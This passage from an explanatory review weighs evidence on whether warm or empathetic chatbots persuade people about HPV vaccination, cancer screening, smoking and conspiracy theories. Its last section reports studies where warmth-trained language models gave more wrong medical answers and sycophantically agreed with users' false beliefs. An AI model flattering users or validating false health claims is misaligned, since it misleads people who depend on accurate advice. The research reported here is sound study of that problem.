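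Obstacles to screening may limit what any message can do, and the case for this is stronger with colonoscopy, which involves bowel preparation, a day off work and, for many people, dread. Consistent with this, intentions to have a colonoscopy rose by an average of 3.3 points across the whole colorectal trial, compared with 8.9 for the stool test. But the AI messages also favoured stool tests, so the obstacles don't explain all of the difference.

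A chatbot can still help with some practical obstacles. In the Chinese trial by Hou and colleagues, access to a chatbot led to more bookings but did not make parents more willing to vaccinate.

### A gain too small to show

Empathy might persuade people, but by too little for a trial of this size to detect. The default chatbot scored 0.33 points higher than the leaflets for empathy, on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point of empathy adds 5 points out of 100 to intention. The chatbot's extra empathy would then add 0.33 × 5, or 1.65 points.

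The trial was far too small to detect a difference of 1.65 points. The chatbot came out 1.35 points behind the leaflets, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way. A trial would need roughly 3,700 parents in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.65-point difference. This one had about 324, and even the planned 431 would have been far too few.

For this trial to have had an 80% chance of detecting the effect of 0.33 extra points of empathy on intention, each point of empathy would have to raise intention by about 20 points. Going from the lowest empathy rating to the highest would then add 80 points, which is unrealistic for a three-minute conversation.

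Small effects are normal in persuasion research. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 ways to vary a message, such as telling a story or not. For a typical variation, the average effect was a correlation of about 0.10 (a Cohen's d of about 0.2). An effect of that size in the HPV trial would be 5 points of intention, and the trial's comparison is so imprecise that it would detect such an effect only about 60% of the time.

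The colorectal trial suggests some limit on how much empathy raises intention. Its chatbot scored 0.85 points higher on empathy than the expert page, so if each point of empathy added 5 points of intention, the chatbot should have led by about 4 points on intention. It led by 6 for stool tests but was slightly behind for colonoscopy, where the spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 2, which excludes the predicted 4. Either empathy adds less than 5 points of colonoscopy intention per point, or something else about the chatbot, such as how strongly it promoted stool tests, offset the gain.

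### Two paths from message to intention

The calculation above multiplies two effects, or paths. The first is the effect of the message on perceived empathy (0.33 points here), and the second is the effect of perceived empathy on intention (assumed to be 5 points for each point of empathy). Researchers call the product the indirect effect, and the attempt to estimate it mediation analysis.

The direct effect is whatever the indirect effect doesn't explain, and it covers everything else that differs between the messages. If the chatbot's empathy raised its score by 1.65 points but it still finished 1.35 points behind, its other features must have lowered its score by 3 points. In that case, empathy did help, but something else, such as a lack of information, more than offset it. Opposing effects like these can also produce a tie on intention.

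Random assignment lets researchers test how a message affects perceived empathy, but not how perceived empathy affects intentions, because the parents' ratings aren't randomly assigned. In an invented example, half the parents are open to the vaccine. They rate whatever message they get 4 out of 5 for empathy, and their intentions rise by 15 points. The other half are set against it, rate the message 3, and rise by 10. Across all the parents, each extra point of empathy goes with 5 more points of intention. But openness to the vaccine caused both the higher ratings and the larger rise, so a warmer chatbot might be rated higher without raising anyone's intention further.

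Being persuaded can also lead people to rate a message as more empathetic, just as it can raise their ratings of its effectiveness. In the fundraising experiment, people rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

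To estimate properly how empathy affects intention, researchers have to account for everything that affects both. Adjusting for starting intentions helps, but parents with the same score can still differ. A score of 20 could come from a parent who has never thought about the vaccine or from one who has firmly decided against it. It is better to vary empathy at random while keeping the facts the same, as the canvassing experiment did with listening, but the change must affect only empathy. The extra sentence in the conversational chatbot's instructions also cut the number of words by more than half, so it didn't isolate the effect of empathy.

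### What the chatbots wrote to parents who came round

Sehgal and colleagues also examined 449 of the HPV conversations. They had asked GPT-4o which strategies it would use on a hesitant parent, and merged its answers into the list of 23. After GPT-4o-mini scored the sentences, the team grouped strategies that tended to appear together, or to replace one another, into six dimensions. They then checked which dimensions were associated with higher intentions afterwards, adjusting for each parent's starting intention and which chatbot they had used.

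Parents ended with higher intentions to vaccinate when the chatbot referred them to trusted experts and other resources instead of stressing the vaccine's benefits, and when it talked about herd immunity (the protection that vaccinated people give to others) instead of safety concerns. Intentions were also higher after conversations with more evidence and less personalized empathy, by 1.4 points for each unit on that dimension, but this result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p was between 0.05 and 0.1).

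This probably happened because reluctant parents prompted the chatbot to express more empathy, rather than because empathy backfires. Imagine two parents who both start with a score of 20. One asks how to book and gets a list of clinics. The other describes a relative's bad reaction to a vaccine, and the chatbot, which was instructed to acknowledge concerns, says her worry is understandable. She finishes with the lower score and the more empathetic transcript, but her reluctance came before the chatbot's empathy. The researchers also warn that parents' replies shaped what the chatbots wrote.

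The herd immunity result has a similar weakness. The chatbots hardly ever mentioned herd immunity (it averaged 0.02 on the scale) but often discussed safety. The pattern may mostly arise because the chatbots talked more about safety with parents who worried about it, and those parents remained harder to convince.

The favourable result for evidence isn't stable either. In a LASSO regression, which puts all the strategies into one model and shrinks the weights of the less useful ones towards zero, listening and empathy were still associated with lower intentions, but now evidence was too. Referring parents to trusted experts was still associated with higher intentions.

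A separate analysis undermines the idea that warmth does harm. GPT-4o-mini also rated how closely each conversation followed the principles of motivational interviewing. One principle is affirmation, or validating a parent's concerns or strengths, for example by telling her that she clearly cares about doing the right thing. Each extra point of affirmation was associated with intentions about 10 points higher, one of the clearest associations in the analysis. Sharing knowledge respectfully was associated with intentions about 8 points higher, while reflective listening had no clear association.

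Affirmation is surely part of what makes a conversation feel empathetic, and the default chatbot, which parents rated as more empathetic, used more of it. Two kinds of warmth therefore have opposite associations with persuasion here. But cause and effect are unclear for affirmation too, because a parent who is coming round to the vaccine gives the chatbot more to affirm. In one conversation, the chatbot asks whether the parent now feels more comfortable with the vaccine, she says yes, and it replies "I'm glad to hear that!"

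### Which explanations hold up best?

A lack of facts is the best-supported reason for the conversational chatbot's poor result. Its replies were short, and in a large randomized experiment, cutting an AI's replies to a similar length made it less persuasive. The leaflets' denser evidence may have given them an advantage over the default chatbot, but the difference in intention was so small that there may be no shortfall to explain. The small size of the default chatbot's empathy advantage almost explains why it didn't do better than the leaflets. A third of a point of empathy would probably have too small an effect to detect, even if empathy does persuade people.

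The most direct evidence that being heard may improve only the experience, and not persuasion, comes from the canvassing experiment, which used human listeners and was not about health. Practical obstacles could well explain why more people didn't get vaccinated, but they don't explain well why chatbots and static messages tied on intentions. People may judge chatbots and leaflets by different standards, which would distort comparisons between them, but this doesn't explain why an unlabelled AI text received higher ratings. Neither Pennsylvania trial tested whether parents resisted the chatbots because they recognised the attempt to persuade them.

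One trial could distinguish between several of these explanations. It would give every parent the same facts, in either warm or plain wording, and tell a random half of each group that the author's job is to persuade them. If the effect of warmth is as small as the example assumes, the trial would need several thousand parents in each arm.

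## Does making a chatbot warmer or more responsive change what people intend or do?

To test whether warmth persuades, researchers have to change a chatbot's tone but keep its facts the same. The HPV trial didn't do that, because its more conversational chatbot also wrote much less. Some smaller experiments came closer, and most of them found little effect on what people intended to do. But users often didn't notice that the warmer versions were warmer, which makes the results hard to interpret.

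### Sympathetic phrases in a vaccine chatbot

*The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* (Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the cleaner tests, run in Belgium in 2021. The researchers asked 196 unvaccinated adults to spend three to five minutes asking questions of VaccinChat, a chatbot that matched each question to a pre-written answer and didn't use a large language model. About half, chosen at random, got answers with extra phrases expressing empathy and respect for the user's choice, such as "Good question!" and "I understand your concern. This is ultimately about your own body." The others got the same answers without the phrases.

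Users then rated ten statements from 1 to 5, including "I felt understood during the conversation with the chatbot." The average was 2.94 with the phrases and 3.05 without them. The spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.34 to 0.12, so the phrases can't have raised the ratings much. People who saw the phrases were slightly less willing to use the chatbot again or recommend it (3.15 against 3.45), though that difference could be due to chance.

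The sympathetic phrases may have backfired when VaccinChat replied that it didn't understand and asked the user to rephrase. When more than about 4% of its replies were like this, users rated the sympathetic version lower than the plain one. Trzebiński and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that talks like a caring person raises expectations, and so disappoints people more when it can't answer. But only 44 of the 196 users ever got such a reply, and three other measures of conversation quality, including the share of wrong answers, didn't show the same pattern.

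The test of vaccination intention was indirect. In the statistical model, users who felt less understood and less free to choose also moved less towards vaccination. For users who got many failed replies (about 13%), the sympathetic phrases reduced this movement by an estimated 0.06 points on a scale from −5 to 5, which was borderline significant. A health agency could ignore a difference that small. There was no sign that the phrases made people more willing to be vaccinated.

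### What people say they want

Weeks, Cooper and colleagues (2022) held four focus groups with 20 young adults and public health workers while developing VIRA, a vaccine chatbot from Johns Hopkins University (*Chatbot-Delivered COVID-19 Vaccine Communication Message Preferences of Young Adults*). Participants compared several possible answers to the same question. They preferred answers that acknowledged the user's concern before giving the facts, and they mostly disliked jokes, testimonials and logical arguments.

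One opening the focus groups saw was "This is an important question for many people!" The Belgian chatbot used nearly the same line in a set of phrases that did not improve its ratings. The difference in method may explain the conflicting results. A focus group sees the warm and plain answers side by side, so the tone stands out. Someone using a chatbot sees only one version and probably focuses more on whether it answers the question.

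The focus groups also included few of the people a vaccine chatbot is meant to persuade. Eighteen of the 20 participants had already had a COVID-19 vaccine, and the researchers had excluded anyone who said they would definitely refuse one. The participants were therefore largely choosing what they thought other people should hear. Even so, some found certain kinds of warmth insincere. One young woman called "I wondered about that too" a "weird and fake" thing for a chatbot to say.

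Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, found a similar reaction in an experiment with 137 Koreans, most of them young. A scripted chatbot asked participants about a stressful event in their relationships. They were randomly assigned to a version that only asked questions, one that also gave advice, or one that also offered sympathy and encouragement. Participants then rated how effective the chatbot's messages were, from 1 to 7.

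Afterwards, Lee and Hahn showed participants a cartoon in which Allen claims to like an unwanted present, and asked why it did so. Some participants attributed this to thoughts or feelings, such as not wanting to hurt the giver. They rated Allen's messages 4.5 on average, with or without sympathy. Others gave explanations that didn't involve a mind, such as Allen's algorithm. They rated the messages 4.6 on average when Allen only asked questions and 3.2 when it added sympathy. Adding advice caused no comparable drop.

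That is a large drop, but it comes from small groups, since only 54 people across all three arms saw no mind in Allen. Lee and Hahn also measured whether people saw a mind in Allen after the conversation, so hollow-sounding sympathy could have made people think of Allen as a machine. The sympathy was also generic (one of Allen's lines was "I would feel the same way as you"), and a current model would probably write something more specific. The experiment measured only people's opinion of the messages, not whether they coped better with the stress.

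The type of sympathy may also matter. Trzebiński and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and Sundar in which people read a scripted conversation between a user and a chatbot. The chatbot seemed less eerie when it said it was sorry about the user's problem, but more eerie when it claimed to understand the user's feelings, as chatbots meant to be empathetic often do.

### Telling a language model to be empathetic

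A language model can adapt its sympathy to the conversation, which might make it more convincing. In the exercise-coaching study with 13 participants, Li and colleagues built three coaches on GPT-4o. They told one not to be empathetic and left the second with its default manner. The third had an extra component that looked for chances to show empathy, such as when users criticised themselves, and replied as a clinician might. Each participant used all three, changing coach every week for six weeks.

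The coaches did write differently. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the conversations and scored the plain coach clearly lower on every aspect of empathy. Users' own empathy ratings rose only from 4.62 for the plain coach to 4.96 for the most empathetic one, with a margin of error of about 0.8 on each average. Users rated the plain coach slightly more useful (4.06 out of 5, against 3.87) and were slightly more inclined to follow its advice (4.36 against 4.23), though chance could explain both differences.

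People's confidence that they could follow the advice, and their intention to follow it, grew faster with the most empathetic coach than with the plain one. The difference was 0.011 points a day on both measures, which would add up to almost half a point over six weeks. But neither measure was higher on average with the most empathetic coach, so both may have been catching up from a lower start. People reported an average of 4,741 steps a day with the plain coach, 5,217 with the normal one and 4,885 with the most empathetic, with no significant differences. Empathy may influence people who don't consciously notice it, as Li and colleagues suggest, but with 13 people and so many measures, a few favourable results could easily appear by chance.

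An experiment outside health had the same difficulty. *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025) compared empathetic and neutral versions of a chatbot and a robot. The empathetic and neutral chatbots scored about the same for perceived empathy (24.1 and 24.8).

In all three of these experiments, users hardly noticed the controlled changes in wording. If a chatbot told to be warm doesn't feel warmer, its failure to change intentions is weak evidence about whether feeling understood persuades people. The Pennsylvania trials produced differences in perceived empathy of up to 0.85 points out of 5, but the messages they compared also differed in many other ways, which makes the effect of empathy hard to isolate.

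Li and colleagues do cite one study in which empathy and outcomes improved together. In that study, Chauvin and colleagues tested virtual agents with older French adults and found that a less directive agent seemed more empathetic and improved people's motivation and their confidence that they could overcome obstacles to exercise. But the agent also gave people more control over the conversation, so either the control or the sympathy could have helped.

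### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing involves more than a warm tone, because a chatbot can only draw out someone's own reasons for changing by responding to what they say.

In the Hong Kong vaccine trial, Li and colleagues (a different team from the exercise researchers) compared such a chatbot and its accompanying lessons with links to government web pages. They found no clear reduction in hesitancy but some gain in readiness to be vaccinated, most of which disappeared within six months. The chatbot group's lead in readiness was 1.4 points out of 10 straight after the programme, 0.8 after three months and 0.2 after six. Its lead in trust in the government's vaccine information was 11.5 points out of 100 straight after the programme, 2.4 after three months and 4.3 after six. None of the differences at three or six months was statistically significant.

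People were about equally satisfied with the two programmes, rating the chatbot 19.7 out of 32 and the links 19.6. The chatbot programme had some short-term persuasive advantage without being better liked, the reverse of what happened in the HPV trial. The lessons may explain some of this advantage, because no group in the trial got them without the chatbot. One participant enjoyed talking to the chatbot but found the conversations "too long and repetitive", and said it seemed stuck in a loop.

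At the end of each weekly session in the trial, the chatbot asked people how ready they were to be vaccinated. By the fifth week, the average answer was 7.5 out of 10. When the researchers asked the same thing in their own survey after the programme, the average in the same arm was only 4.5. Part of this gap may be an artefact, since the chatbot could only ask people who were still using it, and the survey analysis filled in missing answers and removed outliers. But people may also have been polite to the chatbot. Lee and Hahn cite research showing that people judge a computer's performance more favourably when the same computer asks for their opinion. Having a chatbot ask the questions is therefore a poor way to measure whether its own hour of encouragement worked.

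Researchers studying smoking have measured perceived empathy more directly. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested MIBot, a GPT-4o chatbot. Experienced clinicians helped them refine its instructions so that it gave shorter replies, used simpler language and spent longer getting to know the person before bringing up smoking. Then 106 smokers, most of whom had little confidence that they could quit, talked to it. The whole session took about 19 minutes.

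Average confidence rose from 2.8 out of 10 before the conversation to 4.6 straight after it, and was 4.5 a week later. Readiness to quit hardly changed over the week (up 0.3, not significant). Most participants (92%) said they enjoyed the conversation, but only 66% found it helpful.

Confidence is a sensible outcome to measure because it predicts success in quitting, but the study had no comparison group. Its design also makes some improvement likely even if MIBot did nothing, because some people who report low confidence on one day are just having a bad day, and their scores tend to recover by the next week.

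Earlier chatbots from the same project produced smaller gains in confidence. *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot* reports an increase of 0.8 points among 97 users of a fully scripted version. The increase was 1.3 points for a later version that combined scripted questions with replies written by a language model, and 1.7 points for the fully generative MIBot. Users also rated MIBot as more empathetic than the version before it, at 42 out of 50 compared with 36. More responsive chatbots may both feel more empathetic and work better, but the versions had different users with different starting levels of confidence, and the newer models may have given more useful replies.

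Results were less encouraging in a randomized comparison, *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2022). It assigned 153 smokers to either a chatbot that used motivational interviewing or one that the MIBot researchers describe as neutral but affirming. He and colleagues hoped that motivational interviewing would increase engagement, perceived empathy and the bond between user and chatbot, but the MIBot researchers report that the differences were not significant. Because an affirming chatbot is already fairly warm, the study tested counselling technique more than it tested warmth against coldness.

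### How do human counsellors compare?

MIBot's empathy score comes from a questionnaire designed for patients to rate clinicians. MIBot averaged 42 out of 50, and 11% of users gave it full marks, whereas nurses in an earlier study averaged 46, and 48% of patients gave them full marks. MIBot did especially badly on taking an interest in the user as a whole person and on helping to make a plan.

MIBot followed the rules of motivational interviewing closely. Ali and colleagues had a model classify everything the chatbot wrote, and 98% of it was consistent with the method, compared with 92% in a collection of good human counselling sessions. Following the method closely evidently isn't enough to make people feel as well understood as a nurse does, although patients who have met a nurse in person may also give more generous ratings than paid volunteers rating a program.

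Human counsellors can also achieve larger changes, but they usually have more time. Ali and colleagues cite a study in which smokers' confidence rose by 2.5 points after five sessions of motivational interviewing over ten weeks. MIBot's 1.7-point rise after one session is not obviously worse, though neither figure shows how much confidence would have changed without counselling.

Better evidence for human motivational interviewing comes from randomized trials, including the 14 in the bowel screening review that the colorectal team cited. The Hong Kong researchers also cite work in which health professionals reduced hesitancy about HPV and infant vaccines by combining the method with information. These results support the whole package, which includes a trained person, open questions, practical planning and facts. They don't show how much of the effect would remain if the counsellor were equally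 skilled but less kind.

The exercise-coaching researchers cite psychotherapy research that found a moderately strong correlation between therapists' empathy and how well their clients do. This is a reason to take empathy seriously, but, like correlations between message ratings and persuasion, it doesn't show that one causes the other. Clients who are getting better may well describe their therapists as more understanding, and those who are ready to change may be easier to empathize with.

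### Three minutes or several weeks

Therapy also gives empathy more time to have an effect. Parents in the HPV trial talked to the chatbot only once, but someone who sees a counsellor every week may admit to having smoked, try a suggestion, report that it failed and get a better one. If the counsellor's kindness makes that person more honest or less likely to give up, the benefit may appear only after several meetings.

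The exercise study hints that a continuing relationship with a chatbot can affect people. The chatbot coaches remembered earlier conversations and asked about them, and people got a reminder every 48 hours. Users' ratings of the coaches' empathy rose by roughly a quarter of a point per week whichever version they had. This result was borderline, but it suggests that rapport can build with familiarity alone. One person felt under pressure to exercise because the chatbot would ask about it again, which is a useful effect of the continuing relationship but has little to do with warmth.

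Warmth might matter more for keeping people in the programme. Of the 18 people who dropped out, about nine had last talked to the plain coach and about three to the most empathetic one. With numbers this small, the difference may well be due to chance, but a real difference could have a large effect over several sessions. For example, if 80% of users returned each week to a warm chatbot and 70% to a plain one, 41% of the first group would reach the fifth session, compared with 24% of the second. The warm chatbot could then do more good overall even if each conversation were no more persuasive.

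A single-session trial can't detect this kind of benefit. But more contact doesn't always help. In the exercise study, participants became less inclined to follow the chatbots' suggestions over time, and several complained of repetition.

### Knowing about someone and listening to them

A chatbot can adapt to a person in several ways, and trials often mix them. It can use details the person supplied beforehand, such as age or politics, start from a concern they have stated, such as side effects, or respond throughout to whatever they type. A printed letter could do the first two, by mentioning someone's age or answering a worry they had put on a form, but only a conversation can respond to what they say next.

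The Pennsylvania trials can't separate these, because neither had a group that got the same AI without advance knowledge of the person.

Hackenburg and colleagues did make this comparison in their 2025 political experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults and later appeared in *Science*. In some conversations, the AI had the person's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. In others, it also used details such as age, education and party. Personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points out of 100 on average, and no personalization method added more than one point. A typical conversation moved people by about nine points, so knowing about them beforehand added very little.

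Answering someone's actual concern may still be useful. Giving the AI people's reasons for their view in advance may have added little because they could explain those reasons during the conversation anyway. Personalization might matter more for a single letter or leaflet, where there is no later chance to learn what the reader thinks.

Conversation's advantage over a short written message in the same experiments may depend on the quality of the fixed message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot arguing for immigration with a video of a human advocate, in a trial of 5,198 people. They chose the video because it had worked well in earlier research. They found no detectable difference between the two, either immediately or five weeks later, and both were still persuasive relative to a placebo.

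*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested conversations with an AI on 789 Americans just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. People who discussed their conspiracy theory with the AI believed it less afterwards than a control group did (d = 0.38). The control group combined people who had read a fact sheet with people who had chatted about an irrelevant topic, so this figure doesn't measure the difference between conversation and the fact sheet alone.

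A chatbot also tends to provide more facts than a short text. To isolate the effect of responsiveness, researchers could have one group talk with the chatbot and show each person in a second group the chatbot's messages to someone in the first. Both groups would read the same messages, but only the first would get answers to their own questions.

### Facts or rapport?

Research on conspiracy theories gives the clearest evidence that people can be persuaded without much warmth. In *Just the facts*, Costello and colleagues randomly varied how GPT-4 argued with 1,297 people who believed a conspiracy theory. The conversations weakened people's beliefs even when the AI kept its answers concise, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. They failed to do so in only one of the eight arms, where the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

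David Rand, who has worked on several of these experiments, described a more direct test to Nieman Lab. The AI in the original conversations was very polite and did a lot to build rapport, so the team told it to stop doing that and just present the facts. Rand said "it still works just as well."

The conspiracy results also help assess two explanations for the HPV chatbots' performance. Telling people beforehand that the AI aimed to change their minds made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that an obvious motive is enough to cancel a chatbot's effect. Concise answers also worked, which suggests that the conversational HPV chatbot's problem may have been that its answers lacked evidence, not that they were short.

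Hackenburg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about politics. They randomly gave the AI one of eight instructions. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions 2.3 points more than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Another instruction was based on deep canvassing, in which the canvasser draws out and listens to the other person's views before offering arguments. It was significantly less persuasive than simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible.

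The conversations lasted only about nine minutes, so a chatbot that spent its first few replies asking questions had fewer left for arguments. Listening may also help human canvassers more than it helps a chatbot, for example because people feel that another person has chosen to pay attention to them. But in the canvassing experiment on immigration, good listening did not make even human canvassers more persuasive.

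Across the eight instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, though the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims.

### How far do results on politics apply to health?

Evidence probably matters more than rapport for vaccination too. The leaflets in the HPV trial had the densest evidence and almost no sympathetic language, and no chatbot outperformed them. The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. Agreeing more strongly with a policy requires no further action, but a parent who changes her mind about a vaccine has to arrange an appointment for a child who may be afraid of needles. Many people also hear an argument about housing or transport policy for the first time in such an experiment, while a parent who has put off the HPV vaccine for years may already know the main facts.

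Facts are particularly likely to work against conspiracy theories, because a conspiracy belief is a claim that evidence can contradict. Some objections to vaccines are claims of this kind, such as the belief that the HPV vaccine isn't necessary, but others aren't. A woman who avoids screening because she dreads bad news may accept every statistic and still not go. Warmth seems most likely to help people like her, but none of the experiments on politics or conspiracies included anyone in her position.

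Health agencies also can't copy the most persuasive political chatbots unchanged. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made it persuasive, since another model told to use made-up information was no more persuasive than it was under the ordinary instruction. An agency might therefore be able to restrict a chatbot to checked facts without losing much of its effect, as long as it had enough facts to use.

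### An experiment that would separate the causes

A trial would need to vary warmth and facts independently to find out how much each contributes. Parents hesitant about the HPV vaccine could talk to one of four chatbots, each either warm or neutral and giving either many facts or few. Keeping the facts equal in a live conversation is difficult, because a model told to be kind may also give different information. One solution is to have the model draft a factual reply, then rewrite it in a warm or neutral tone. Researchers would also have to check in a pilot study that people notice the warmth, since participants in the experiments above mostly didn't.

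The table gives invented results, as the number of points by which each chatbot might raise intention on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Chatbot | If only facts matter | If facts and warmth each help | If warmth helps only when there are facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, many facts | 12 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Neutral, many facts | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Warm, few facts | 6 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Neutral, few facts | 6 | 6 | 6 |

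A trial that tested warmth only in messages with many facts would show the same 2.5-point advantage in the last two columns, so it would also need arms with few facts to tell them apart. If warmth helps on its own, an agency could improve even a very short message by making it kinder. But that effort would be wasted on a message without evidence if warmth helps only by making people more receptive to evidence.

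An advantage of 2.5 points is a Cohen's d of about 0.10, taking 25 points as the scatter that remains after adjusting for parents' starting intentions, roughly as in the HPV trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed on each side of the comparison is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.10, this gives about 1,570 people. To measure the effect of warmth, researchers would compare both warm chatbots with both neutral ones, so they would need about 3,140 parents in total, or 785 per chatbot. The same parents can be regrouped to measure the effect of facts, at no extra cost. If 15% were likely to drop out, the trial would have to start with about 3,700.

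Testing whether warmth works better when there are more facts requires many more people. Researchers would have to estimate the effect of warmth separately in each half of the trial and then subtract one from the other, which combines the uncertainty of both. Detecting a 2.5-point difference between those effects, as in the last column, would take four times as many people, or about 12,560, compared with the 1,297 in the HPV trial.

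The smaller trial would still be worth running. Its margin of error would be about 1.75 points either way, so a finding of no difference between warm and neutral chatbots would rule out the 2.5-point benefit of warmth that the trial was designed to detect.

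## Can a warm tone make wrong health advice harder to notice?

A developer who makes a chatbot friendlier may unintentionally make it less accurate. Users are then safe only if they notice any errors, and a kind tone might make those errors harder to notice.

A warm tone could lead a chatbot to make more mistakes, and it could make users more likely to believe the mistakes it makes. Either could happen without the other. There is much better evidence on whether warmth increases mistakes than on whether it makes users believe them.

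### Do warmer models make more mistakes?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five language models to sound warmer and measured how much more often the models gave wrong answers. The five ranged from Llama-8b, a small Meta model, to GPT-4o, which the HPV chatbots also used.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style, with more sympathy, validation and informal language, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. Then they trained each model on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models seemed warmer.

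Both versions of each model then answered questions from four standard tests. One was MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, which the team reworded to sound like someone asking a chatbot about a relative. The warm versions did worse on all four tests.

| Test | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 8.4 |
| MASK Disinformation (conspiracy theories) | 5.4 |
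| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 |

Overall, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points. The average relative increase was 60.3%, which is much larger because it is measured against the original error rate. For example, a model that goes from 10 wrong answers in 100 to 17 has an error rate 7 percentage points higher, but it makes 70% more errors.

The paper's abstract gives larger figures, 10 to 30 percentage points, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats them. All four averages in the table are below 10, so the abstract's range must describe particular models or harder conditions.

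Two of those harder conditions, sadness and mistaken beliefs, are common in conversations about health. When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness had no clear effect on the gap. When they added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. With both a mistaken belief and an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. A parent combines the two when she tells a chatbot that she is frightened and has heard that the HPV vaccine causes infertility.

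The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the study, gives a medical example. Most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model replied that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, so models may learn from human writing that kindness and agreement go together. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness when developers trained the original models.

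The rise in errors was still 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for reply length. The adjustment mattered because warm replies were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877), which might have left less room for correct information.

When the researchers instructed three of the models to be warm instead of retraining them, accuracy fell less, and the drops varied more between models and tests. Accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points for one model and 12 for another when the user stated a false belief. The Pennsylvania trials also relied on instructions, so these results are a closer comparison for them than the retraining results.

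### Was it the warmth or the retraining?

Retraining can damage a model, whatever style it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. Retraining on these conversations therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

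But training a model to sound cold also changes its style. Learning to be direct and concise might help it answer factual questions, which could hide some damage from the retraining. A fairer control would retrain the model on the original replies, with their style unchanged.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran that control on three small models, using 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. These are the shares of MedQA questions each model answered correctly.

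| Model | Before retraining | Retrained on original replies | Retrained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 58% | 59% |

All three models got worse at medical questions, by almost the same amount with or without the warm style. The test had 500 questions, too few to reliably detect a difference of one point. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual tests. When they trained the models on a smaller set of examples that resembled the tests, warm replies changed MedQA scores by no more than 2 points.

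This seriously challenges the Nature study but doesn't overturn it. Retraining may harm small models more easily. In the Nature study, Llama-8b was the only one of the five models to lose general knowledge after warmth training, and Shi and colleagues retrained only models of about that size or smaller. They also used MedQA in multiple-choice form, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers, which give a model more room to reassure or agree.

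Shi and colleagues also found that instructions alone can greatly affect accuracy. The warmth instructions used in the Nature study cut Llama's accuracy on a medical reasoning test from 43% to 22%, but raised its score on maths problems from 39% to 65%. The same instructions reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on general knowledge from 73% to 62%, but instructions to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided that loss.

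Even without any request for warmth, the ordinary Llama model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 43% to 29% when the researchers added emotional sentences to them. Sometimes it referred the user to a crisis service instead of answering.

Warmth training doesn't have to weaken a model's safeguards, either. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that made every model tested warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. Making a model warmer can make it less accurate, but how much depends heavily on the model and the method. All five models in the Nature study are now old, and its results don't give an error rate for any chatbot a health agency might use today.

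### Can people tell good AI health advice from bad?

People often can't tell when health advice is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), later published in the journal NEJM AI, Shekar and colleagues asked members of the public to judge answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors and others from an AI, and the researchers had sorted the AI answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups.

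Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from the AI. They rated its low-accuracy answers slightly higher than the doctors' answers on every measure, including validity, trustworthiness and completeness, though these differences weren't statistically significant. The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on most measures, so accuracy may have had some influence, but not enough to make participants rate the low-accuracy answers below the doctors'.

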